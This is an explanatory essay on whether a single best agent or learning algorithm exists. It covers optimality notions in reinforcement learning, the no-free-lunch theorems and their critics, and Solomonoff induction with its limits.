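# Is there a single best agent algorithm, and what would it mean to run out of better ones?

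## What would it mean for one agent algorithm to be the best?

An agent algorithm is a program that learns about an unknown environment and acts in it to reach goals. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes an early example, the deep Q-network. Its designers used the same algorithm for 49 Atari video games. It learned from the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score, and it reached at least 75 percent of a human tester's performance on 29 of the games. This raises the question of whether a single program could learn and act best in every possible environment.

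Computer scientists who work on general (or universal) reinforcement learning treat this as a mathematical problem. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, describes their aim as finding out what optimal behaviour is when one assumes as little as possible about the environment. "Best" has several exact meanings, and an agent can be best in one sense and poor in another.

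### The agent, the environment and the score

In the standard model, an agent and its environment interact in a loop. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and outgoing data packets, the observations are camera and sensor readings, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

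A history is the list of everything that has passed between the agent and the environment so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward for every history and action. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a diner who picks pizza or pasta every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes eating the same dish twice in a row. The reward for pizza tonight depends on last night's dinner, so a policy that ignores last night's dinner can choose badly. In general, the environment's response may depend on the entire history.

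The model rests on two assumptions that matter later. One is that the agent and its environment are separate systems that interact only through actions, observations and rewards. This fits a chess program better than a robot, whose computer is itself part of the world. The other is that a stream of numbers can express any goal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) trace this "reward hypothesis" to the computer scientist Richard Sutton and extend the theory to other kinds of goals.

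Rewards added up over an endless life can give an infinite total for good and mediocre policies alike. Researchers therefore discount: they give later rewards less weight, in such a way that all the weights together have a finite sum. The commonest scheme, geometric discounting, multiplies the weight by a fixed number γ between 0 and 1 at every step. The value of a policy in an environment, from a given history onward, is then

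V = (1 − γ) · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and E stands for the average over whatever is random in the policy and the environment. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the factor (1 − γ) keeps the value between 0 and 1 as well. With γ = 0.99, everything more than 459 steps ahead contributes less than one hundredth.

Lattimore and Hutter mention that γ can be read as the probability that the agent survives each step, if it cares about nothing after its death. But no theorem determines the right γ, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one policy earns 0.5 at every step, while another earns nothing for 100 steps and 1 at every step from then on. The first is worth 0.5 at any γ, while the second is worth almost nothing at γ = 0.9 and about 0.90 at γ = 0.999. Some other discounting schemes can make an agent keep changing its plans. Lattimore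 and Hutter describe an agent that always looks exactly two steps ahead, in a world where the payoff for stopping grows with every step of delay. At each step it plans to stop at the next one, but then it changes its plan, so it never collects anything. Geometric discounting avoids this problem because the passing of time alone does not change the agent's plans.

### The program and what it learns

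An agent algorithm is distinct from the knowledge and skills it picks up while running. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI system's source code to DNA and the state of its memory to a lifetime's experience. If one copy of a program has only played chess and another has only played Go, they know different things but run the same algorithm.

A policy gives an action for every possible history, so it specifies how the agent behaves after ten steps of experience and after ten million. Learning is therefore part of the policy, and the policy's value at the outset reflects both the reward the agent misses through ignorance and the reward it gains from what it learns.

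Two programs can produce the same policy even if one takes a second per action and the other takes a century, so they are equally good only if we ignore computation time. The line between algorithm and knowledge is also less sharp than the comparison with DNA suggests, because a programmer can write an encyclopedia into the source code. A program with the right facts built in will beat one that starts with none wherever those facts hold. Any claim that one algorithm is best must therefore specify what the algorithm may assume before its first observation.

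### Programs, universal machines and description length

Comparing all programs in all environments requires a precise idea of what a program can do. A task is computable if some program carries it out and always finishes. For example, deciding whether a whole number is prime is computable because a program can try every smaller number above 1 as a divisor and then stop. Deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop is not computable. If a program could decide this, a programmer could use it to build a second program that checks whether its own code stops and then does the opposite, which would make the first program's answer wrong.

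The usual formal model of a computer is the Turing machine, a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can run any program because it can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitate it. Universal machines can be very small. The TalkOrigins Archive lists one that Marvin Minsky found in 1962 with 7 states and 4 symbols, so its table covers only 28 combinations of state and symbol. There are infinitely many universal machines, and choosing one is like choosing a programming language.

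Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple an object is by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on such a machine. Hutter, in *Algorithmic complexity*, compares two strings of 32 binary digits. One repeats 01 throughout, so "16 repetitions of 01" describes it in full. The other begins 110010000110 and has no evident pattern, so presumably its shortest description is the string itself. The difference grows with length, because a million repetitions of 01 need a program barely longer than sixteen do, while a patternless string needs a program that grows along with it.

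The measure depends on the machine. Somebody could design a universal machine with a short instruction that prints the patternless string, and on that machine the string would be simple. But a program for one universal machine can run on any other through an interpreter of fixed length, so two machines can disagree about an object's complexity by at most a constant, however long the object is. For objects of a few dozen bits, that constant can outweigh everything else, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

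A program can also describe an environment. Many results on best agents concern all computable environments, often with a starting belief, called a universal prior, that favours those with short descriptions. In the usual version, each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight.

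### Two levers

An agent faces two levers. In one world, pulling the left lever first brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on, whatever the agent does afterwards, and pulling the right lever first brings 0 for ever. In a second world, the payoffs are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before its first pull. Hutter (2003) analysed this case under the name "HeavenHell" in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

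An agent that knew which lever its world rewards would pull that lever and have a value of 1. An agent that does not know must pull left with the same probability p in both worlds, so its value is p in the world that rewards left and 1 − p in the world that rewards right. To be best in both, it would need p to equal both 1 and 0. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the agent lacks information that it can get only by pulling a lever.

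The harm depends on whether mistakes can be undone. If the agent can choose either lever afresh at every step, a wrong guess loses it only one step's reward before it switches. At γ = 0.99, its value is 0.99 instead of 1. There is still no policy that is strictly best in both worlds, but the loss is small. Many reversible mistakes can still add up to a large loss. In another of Hutter's examples, only one of N actions is correct, and the agent has to try them one by one. Any policy that tries them in a fixed order will, in some world, fail N − 1 times first. With a thousand levers and γ = 0.99, the agent's value in that world is about 0.00004.

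So no policy is best in every world, but under mild conditions any one known world has a best policy. Lattimore and Hutter proved this for rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many actions and observations, and discount weights with a finite sum. With finitely many actions and observations, only finitely many deterministic policies differ within the first m steps, so one of them must do best over those steps. Discounting makes everything after step m count for less and less as m grows, and a limiting argument then yields a best policy for the whole future.

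Without discounting, an optimal policy may not exist. Wyeth and Hutter describe a world with a single reward, which the agent may claim at any step t and which is worth 1 − 1/t. Claiming it at step 2 yields 0.5, and at step 100 yields 0.99. Waiting one more step always yields more, but waiting forever yields nothing, so for every policy there is a better one. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.9, the best time to claim is step 4. Aslanides and colleagues note that unbounded rewards can also leave an agent without an optimal policy.

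Knowing that a best policy exists is of little practical help in finding it, because the number of possible policies grows so quickly. With two actions and two possible responses per step, there are 128 deterministic policies for three steps and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ for ten. Hutter remarks that the best policy for a known environment is easy to define because assuming full knowledge makes the problem trivial.

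The same theorem covers an agent that is unsure which world it is in, provided it starts from a fixed prior, which gives each candidate world a definite weight. The weighted blend of these worlds behaves like a single environment with extra randomness, and that environment has an optimal policy. If the left-paying world has a weight of 0.6 and the right-paying world 0.4, the best policy pulls left, for an average value of 0.6. If the weights are swapped, the best policy pulls right. Each policy is optimal for its own prior but earns nothing in one of the two worlds. A proof that an agent is best on average therefore doesn't show that it is the best agent unless we can also explain why its prior is the right one.

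### What "optimal" can mean

Leike sets out eight notions of optimality. Some are hopeless as general standards, such as receiving the maximum reward at every step, which many environments never allow. Five meanings, four from Leike's list and one that brings in the computer, carry most of the debate:

- Best in a known environment: no policy has a higher value in this one world, from any history onward.
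- Best on average under a prior (Bayes-optimal): no policy has a higher average value over the candidate worlds, weighted by the prior.
- Unbeaten everywhere (Pareto optimal): no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one.
- Best in the limit (asymptotically optimal): the gap between the agent's value and the best value available from its current situation shrinks to zero over time.
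- Best for a given computer (bounded optimality): no other program that the machine can run in time scores higher on the given tasks.

The lever example shows how much these standards differ. In the irreversible version, every policy is unbeaten because any change in p that helps in one world hurts in the other, so being unbeaten cannot select a policy. Every policy is also best in the limit, because an agent that has pulled the wrong lever gets 0 forever, and by then no agent in its situation could get more. Being best on average does select a lever, but only because the prior already gives one world a higher probability.

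Researchers are still proving new results about several of these senses of "best". AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, is best on average under a universal prior, but Genewein and colleagues stress that it does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an agent that, in the limit, comes within any chosen margin of the best performance. Unlike earlier agents with such guarantees, it does not build an explicit model of its environment.

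### Three separate questions

"Is there a single best agent algorithm?" can now be taken in three ways, and the answers need not agree.

In one version of the question, there are no limits on computation. Only an agent's policy matters, and the candidates include agents that no computer could run, such as AIXI. Researchers still disagree about which standard of optimality to use, and whether anything singles out a particular prior, universal machine and way of discounting.

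"Best" could also mean the best program for a real machine. Time and memory then affect the score, and even an excellent plan is useless if it comes too late to act on. The best program may depend on the hardware and the tasks, so it is an open question whether one program, or one method for producing programs, could stay at or near the top across many machines.

The practical version of the question is whether we could reach designs that leave few improvements worth searching for. Improvement here means greater algorithmic efficiency, so that a method needs less computation to reach a given level of performance. Engineers could run out of worthwhile improvements without ever finding a provably best program. They could also have a complete theory of the ideal agent and still be far from building a good one. Genewein and colleagues compare this to thermodynamics, which does not provide a recipe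 for a modern combustion engine.

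## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a best learner?

The two levers show that no policy is best in every world, but some learners could still be better than others on average. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, seem to rule out even that. The computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the first ones for supervised learning, in which a learner sees some examples with their correct labels and then must label new ones. Wolpert took them to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, as *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) reports.

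### Counting the possibilities

Suppose two learners have seen all but three of the examples in a small problem, and every example has the label 0 or 1. The three unseen labels have eight possible combinations. One learner guesses 111 because it has seen mostly 1s. The other guesses 010.

| True labels | Correct if the guess is 111 | Correct if the guess is 010 |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 |
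| 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 3 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Both learners get half the labels right, and so would a learner with any other guess, because each unseen example is labeled 1 in four of the rows and 0 in the other four. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the general count. With n examples, k possible labels and m examples already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ labelings fit the data. For any unseen example, each label appears in exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them. Every guess is therefore right in 1/k of these labelings, whatever the training data were and however the learner used them.

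Feedback after each guess does not help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty and then finds out. There are 8 possible histories over three days, and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Wolpert concluded from results of this kind that cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever candidate does best on data held back for testing, has no more formal justification than choosing the candidate that does worst.

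In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search, where the aim is to find the highest value of an unknown function by testing one point at a time, as a chemist might test one mixture of drugs after another. If all functions are equally likely, the values found so far carry no information about the rest. A method that climbs towards higher values then needs as many tests on average as one that heads downhill. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint found that all search methods are equal on every measure of performance if and only if rearranging a function's values among the points never changes the function's probability (cited in Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016, *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*).

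### The premise that does the work

These theorems depend on how one averages over problems. The simplest versions give every possible problem the same weight, so they average almost entirely over problems with no pattern to learn. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label a thousand examples with 0s and 1s, but far fewer short programs to describe them. Fewer than one labeling in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than the plain list of labels.

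*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) illustrates how strange the premise is. If all possible sequences of sky colours are equally likely, then even after a thousand years of blue skies, green is as likely as blue tomorrow. It is unsurprising that all learners perform equally under this premise, because it already rules out learning from experience.

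Wolpert's defence was that nobody can show by pure reasoning that the world is not like this, and that among all possible weightings of problems, as many favour one learner as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only replaces a uniform average over problems with a uniform average over weightings, which needs justification just as much. They put the burden of proof on Wolpert, and doubt that it makes sense to speak of objective probabilities for entire learning problems. Their answer seems right as a reply to the claim that all learners are equivalent, but it does not supply a better weighting.

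### Weighting problems by simplicity

Lattimore and Hutter propose the universal prior, which gives more weight to problems with short descriptions. They prove that under this prior, some learner has an average error below one half if the problem is large enough.

Suppose ten examples remain unseen. If every training label is 1, the learner guesses 1 for the rest. Otherwise it guesses all 0s or all 1s, whichever has the lower average error, so on average it is wrong at most half the time. When the training labels are all 1, 1,024 labelings of the full set fit them. The labeling that continues with 1s keeps at least a fixed weight however large the problem grows, because "always 1" is a short program. The other 1,023 lose weight as the problem grows, because a program for any of them must also specify where the run of 1s breaks. So when the problem is large enough, the learner gains more from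 the all-1s labeling than it can lose on the others.

This restores a difference between learners, but the proof guarantees only a tiny one, and Lattimore and Hutter call their result "extremely weak". They get a stronger result with a learner that picks the simplest labeling consistent with its training data. No program can compute that learner exactly, and it needs suitable data. In their example, the task is to label the sixteen four-digit binary strings by their first digit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule is "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. A random selection of training strings would probably reveal the true rule.

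For search, the universal prior gives only a limited advantage. Everitt and colleagues prove that some search methods do beat others under this prior, but that the average number of probes needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of points. This is because a function can be simple to describe but hard to search. For example, a function that is 1 at a single point among a million and 0 everywhere else has considerable weight under the prior, since about 20 bits are enough to specify the point. Yet any method that doesn't know the location needs about 500,000 probes on average, because each 0 rules out only one point.

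Every computable search method has a simple worst case. A short program can simulate the method on all possible functions and output one whose maximum the method finds last. The length of that program doesn't depend on the number of points, so the function's weight under a simplicity prior doesn't shrink as the search space grows.

Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result. The theorem guarantees only that a search method with a 100-bit description must probe a share of the space on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it allows very large differences between methods in practice. The result still matters for agents because they have to choose what to try as well as predict what will happen, and a preference for simplicity helps far more with prediction than with search.

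### Do neural networks favour simple data?

A simplicity-weighted average matters in practice only if real problems are simple and real learners favour simple answers. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested both in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, counting the network's size as part of the compressed file. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, and for two standard image datasets, the compressed file was much smaller than the plain list of labels. Uniformly random labels can almost never be compressed this much.

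They then looked for the same preference in the networks:

- They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas. For instance, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did.
- GPT-3 might have picked up this habit from human text, so they also tested GPT-2 models with random parameters and no training at all. These too produced simple, repetitive sequences of ten binary digits far more often than complex ones.
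- They turned tables about matters such as airline delays into pictures, with one pixel per column, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still predicted well, although neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other.

Goldblum and colleagues also calculated how far test results can be trusted when a program chooses the learner. Even if the program picks the best of 100 million models on 20,000 test examples, there is a more than 99 percent chance that the chosen model's measured error will be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. One automatic procedure can therefore choose among many specialised methods with little risk of picking one that did well only by luck.

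The untrained GPT-2 models are the most telling case, because their preference cannot come from data. But these are old models, and the tests measured simplicity in small artificial languages. Researchers have since looked for the mechanism. Ebtekar and colleagues point to a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that in a wide network, a disproportionate share of the possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random setting that fits the data is therefore more likely to compute a simple function. In 2026 Arthur Jacot showed, under certain assumptions, that a measure of the size of a network's parameters closely tracks the size of the smallest circuit that does the same job. It is unclear whether ordinary training makes that measure small, and nobody has shown that networks favour all short programs.

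### What justifies the preference?

None of this explains why a learner should expect simplicity in the first place. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that anyone who replaces the uniform weighting with another must justify the replacement too, and that it is unclear where such a justification could come from. Their point is about non-uniform weightings in general, so it also applies to those that favor simplicity. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) says much the same about the universal prior, arguing that no prior is universal in the sense that matters for justifying induction.

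Ebtekar and colleagues show that the past success of simple explanations can't justify favouring them, because learning which problems to expect is itself a learning problem, so the counting argument applies to it too. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that turns each of 19 numbers into one of the same 19, with all possible rules equally common. Each day the creatures face one number, and only those whose rule returns it unchanged survive. After three days, all the survivors have a perfect record, but when they face a new number on the fourth day, only one in 19 survives. Evolution can favour good learners only if some rules are more common than others in the initial population.

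They therefore ask Goldblum and colleagues what "low complexity" is relative to, and why. Any weighting amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language where whatever the weighting favours has a short name. They themselves propose favouring what is accessible, meaning whatever a short program can produce from the information the learner already has. They prove that a rival can predict much better than their ideal predictor, which needs unlimited computation, only if the rival's code contains extra information about the data. The ideal predictor may still fail, but nobody could have written a much better one without knowing something more. This justification depends on which alternatives are available rather than on a claim that the world is simple.

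Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a more modest answer. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and an explicit set of assumptions about the problem. Relative to those assumptions, we can prove that cross-validation is better than its opposite, and we don't need a theory of all possible problems to use it.

### The theorems in arguments about general intelligence

François Chollet, creator of the Keras software library, used the theorems in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because no problem-solving algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

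Yudkowsky's main example is a coin of unknown bias. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Another uses Laplace's rule: after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). If heads has a true probability of 0.73, the first predictor is ideal, but Laplace's rule comes close after a couple of hundred flips. If the true probability is 0.07, Laplace's rule learns that too, while the first predictor never does. A person can also notice a repeating sequence of heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule would treat as a coin that lands heads a third of the time. The most general of these methods is Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable but can learn any pattern a program can generate.

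Each step up the scale covers more of the worlds that contain patterns, and loses little performance in the worlds that contain none. If we count only right and wrong guesses and average uniformly over all worlds, the loss is zero, because by the theorem every learner gets half of its guesses right. This answers Chollet's use of the theorem, since a general intelligence does not need to predict noise. Chollet's other claim, that human intelligence is specialised for human life, is empirical, and the theorem neither supports nor refutes it.

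The dispute came back in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory to search through many moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis brought up no free lunch and conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he argued that, in theory, a system with the architecture of a brain or a large AI model can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

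LeCun and his co-authors make their case more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They write that even if brains could in theory compute anything, people have finite time and memory and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also restate no free lunch in terms of energy, arguing that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

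The energy argument differs from Wolpert's theorems, which concern what data can reveal and hold even with unlimited energy and computation. It also assumes that tasks have little in common, whereas experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that many real tasks share structure that one learner can exploit. The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that finite systems must specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves want AI that can learn to outdo people at anything important, which the no-free-lunch theorems do not forbid.

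### What survives without the average

A weaker result needs no weighting of problems. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam considered an arbitrary program that predicts the next digit of a binary sequence. If each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts, the program is wrong at every step. But a program can generate this sequence, so another program can predict it perfectly. One can also build a new predictor that learns this sequence and everything the old one could, although the same method then produces a sequence that the new predictor always gets wrong.

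*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) extends such results to several kinds of prediction and standards of success. In some cases, every learner has a rival that succeeds in all the same situations and in some others. Some learners are then strictly better than others, contrary to the slogan that all learners are equivalent, but none is best. In other cases, a learner has a rival that succeeds only where the learner fails, so neither is better overall.

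The theorems therefore rule out a learner that relies on data alone and succeeds wherever any other learner could, but not one that is best under a given weighting of problems or one that does well on nearly every problem people care about. In Putnam's argument, the sequence that defeats a predictor is sure to be computable only if the predictor is, so a predictor that no computer can run might still learn every computable pattern.

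## Can one predictor learn every computable pattern?

In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that can learn every computable pattern. It reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives probabilities for each digit before it appears. Predicting is easier than acting because a forecast does not change what happens next, whereas an agent that pulls the wrong lever can ruin its whole future. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, gives the example of forecasting how the planets move across the sky, since a wrong forecast does not affect their motion. So if any kind of learning has a single best method, prediction should.

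### A mixture of all programs

Solomonoff's method, now known as Solomonoff induction, averages the forecasts of many candidate explanations and shifts weight towards those that have predicted well. Legg illustrates this kind of average with a coin that is double-headed, double-tailed or fair, each with a starting weight of one third. Four heads in a row rule out the double-tailed coin. A fair coin had one chance in 16 of producing them, so its weight falls to 1/17, and the double-headed coin's weight rises to 16/17. The mixture then gives heads a probability of 33/34 on the next flip.

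Solomonoff replaced the three coins with every program that a universal machine can run. A program of ℓ bits gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, which is the chance of writing that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The prior probability of a string x is then

M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over every program p whose output begins with x

and the probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)). Suppose that only two programs fit the data 111. One has 10 bits and prints 1s for ever, while the other has 15 bits and prints three 1s followed by 0s. The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the next digit is 1 with probability 32/33.

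Some sources are random, so another version of the method averages over probability rules instead of fixed outputs. It gives each source μ the weight 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies μ. The two versions assign the same probabilities up to a constant factor.

The second version makes the method's central property easy to derive. Write ξ(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to x. It is a sum with one term for each candidate source ν:

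ξ(x) = the sum of 2^−K(ν) · ν(x) over all sources ν

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. For the true source μ, this means

ξ(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) · μ(x)

The mixture assigns x at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ assigns it, however long x grows. Theorists call this property dominance.

For a source of 100 bits, the fraction is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, but this tiny weight is only a one-time handicap. Suppose a predictor's loss on each digit is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the digit that appeared. The mixture's total loss then exceeds that of μ by at most 100 bits, which over a million digits comes to 0.0001 bits per digit. Sterkenburg stresses that a guarantee of this kind holds on every sequence, including those that no program could generate. Therefore, no computable predictor can beat the mixture by more bits than it takes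 to write that predictor down.

### How many mistakes it makes

Suppose a 100-bit program prints the sequence. The mixture then always gives the digits so far a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If we always guess the digit that is more likely under the mixture, every wrong guess at least halves this probability. We can therefore guess wrong at most 100 times, however long the sequence runs.

With a random source, even a perfect predictor guesses wrong, so we compare the mixture's forecast with the true probability. At each step, we square the difference and average it over the sequences that the source could have produced. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these averages, added up over an endless sequence, come to at most

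(ln 2)/2 × K(μ)

For a source of 100 bits, the total is about 35. A typical error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so errors of that size can occur on at most about 3,500 steps.

The proof uses a general inequality to show that the total squared error is at most half the average of ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)). By dominance, the ratio is never more than 2^K(μ), so the logarithm is at most K(μ) × ln 2. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the same bound with an added constant, because they measure complexity by the length of a program that computes the source. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* extends the analysis to wrong guesses and shows that the method guesses as well as any other scheme, apart from a correction on the order of a square root.

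The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A short program can print a million 0s and then switch to 1s, and the mixture will probably predict another 0 at the switch. The bound is also an average over possible sequences, so, as *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains, later errors must be small after most histories but can be large after some.

The guarantee weakens further when only part of a sequence follows a pattern. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider sequences such as 001100001100, in which every second digit copies the one before it and the other digits are arbitrary. The predictor's error on the copied digits shrinks to zero, but they prove that the total error can still grow without limit, though perhaps very slowly. Many practical tasks have this form. For example, a simple rule may separate colour films from black-and-white ones though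 no simple program describes the films themselves. The total becomes finite again if the predictor takes the films as given and predicts only their labels. Researchers who study agents use this version because an agent need not predict its own actions.

### What depends on the choice of machine

Two universal machines can disagree about an object's complexity by at most a constant, a result known as the invariance theorem. Two versions of Solomonoff's prior therefore always agree to within a constant factor, which hardly matters when the data is long enough.

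When there is little data, the choice of machine can determine whether the error bound is useful at all. Suppose a source takes 100 bits on one machine, and a second machine needs a 1,000-bit interpreter to run the first machine's programs. On the second machine the source may take 1,100 bits, which raises the bound on total squared error from 35 to about 381. A predictor that always answers "one half" has a squared error of at most 0.25 per digit, so for the first 1,500 digits the second machine's bound is no better than that predictor's error. Other machines give worse bounds, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that there is no limit to how bad the bound can get.

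Legg gives the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people expect 9 next, but the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) fits the same four numbers and gives 33. On ordinary machines, the odd numbers have the shorter program. But somebody could build a universal machine on which the longer formula is a single instruction, and a predictor based on that machine would predict 33. We can't tell from the first four numbers which machine is the better choice, though the predictor would correct itself if the fifth number turned out to be 9.

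Defenders reply that the alternatives are even more arbitrary. If we divide the possibilities for a coin into "fair", "biased towards heads" and "biased towards tails" and weight them equally, "fair" gets one third, but it gets one half if we divide them into just "fair" and "biased". Legg argues that under the universal prior, simple redescriptions like this change the weights only by a small constant factor. Hutter, in *On universal prediction and Bayesian confirmation*, goes further and credits Solomonoff with a "rigorous, unique, formal, and universal choice" of prior. The invariance theorem supports "universal" much better than "unique". Sterkenburg points out that for any two versions of the predictor, there are some sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

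### Why no computer can run it

To calculate M(x), we would have to know which programs print x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and no general method can tell these from programs that never will. We can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add up the weights of those that have printed x so far. This estimate can only rise towards M(x), but we never learn how far below M(x) it still is. The forecast is harder to approximate because we have to estimate it as a ratio of two such estimates, which can rise or fall as they improve.

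Putnam's 1963 argument applies to every computable predictor, so a cleverer design cannot avoid the problem. Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define how strongly any body of evidence supports any prediction. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam saw such a definition as the design for a "cleverest possible" learning machine.

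For example, a predictor might guess whichever digit has appeared more often so far, or 0 if there is a tie. At each step, we write down the opposite of its guess.

| Digits so far | The predictor's guess | Digit we write |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The result is 10101…, which a child could continue, yet the predictor gets every digit wrong.

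We can repair the predictor by having it continue the pattern 10101… as long as the digits match it, and otherwise follow the majority. The construction then produces 0110101010…, starting with 0 because the repaired predictor first predicts 1. The repaired predictor is wrong at every step of this sequence. Having the predictor output probabilities does not help either, because we can always write whichever digit it gives a lower probability.

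The argument does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor because nobody can run the predictor to find out what it will guess. If it were computable, it could not learn every computable pattern.

Carnap doubted that all computable patterns matter. Putnam had given the example of a sequence in which exactly the prime-numbered positions are red, and argued that existing scientific methods could discover such a law, so an adequate theory of those methods must allow for it. Carnap answered that no physicist would take the law seriously.

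Putnam also thought scientists avoid the trap by using the earliest proposed hypothesis that still fits the data. Kevin Kelly and colleagues questioned this in 1994, and Sterkenburg develops their objection. If a program generates the proposals, the whole procedure is computable and the construction defeats it. If the proposals come from an uncomputable source outside the method, a Bayesian mixture could use that source too.

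### Powerful predictors must be complex

Putnam's argument leaves open whether a short program could learn all but very complicated sequences, where learning a sequence means guessing every digit correctly from some point on. Legg proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short program can.

Some simple predictors learn very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a billion random digits and continues with 0s. Learning all sequences up to a given complexity is harder. For any predictor, a program can defeat it by writing the opposite of each of its guesses. That program consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to flip each digit, so the sequence it writes is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least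 n minus a constant.

Legg also shows that this is nearly enough, because some predictor with a complexity of about n + 2 log₂ n learns all sequences of complexity up to n. For n = 100, this is about 114 bits, plus a constant. The predictor stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. Before each guess, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have printed enough digits, then uses one that matches the data to predict the next digit. Once the sequence is long enough, only the programs that print forever can have printed that many digits. The stored number takes up most of the predictor's length, and the predictor cannot learn it from the sequence.

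Another of Legg's results makes this much less discouraging. Suppose a program can print the first n digits of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps whenever n is large enough. A single short predictor learns every such sequence, and the same holds for any faster-growing computable limit. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore ones nobody could compute in practice. The short predictor is extremely slow, however. To guess the 51st digit, it runs every program of up to 50 bits for 2⁵¹ steps each, or about 5 × 10³⁰ steps in all.

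Legg's last theorem applies to any formal system of mathematics that can express the claim "this predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n" and proves no false claims of this kind. Once n is large enough, the system cannot prove the claim for any predictor, even though the claim is true of infinitely many.

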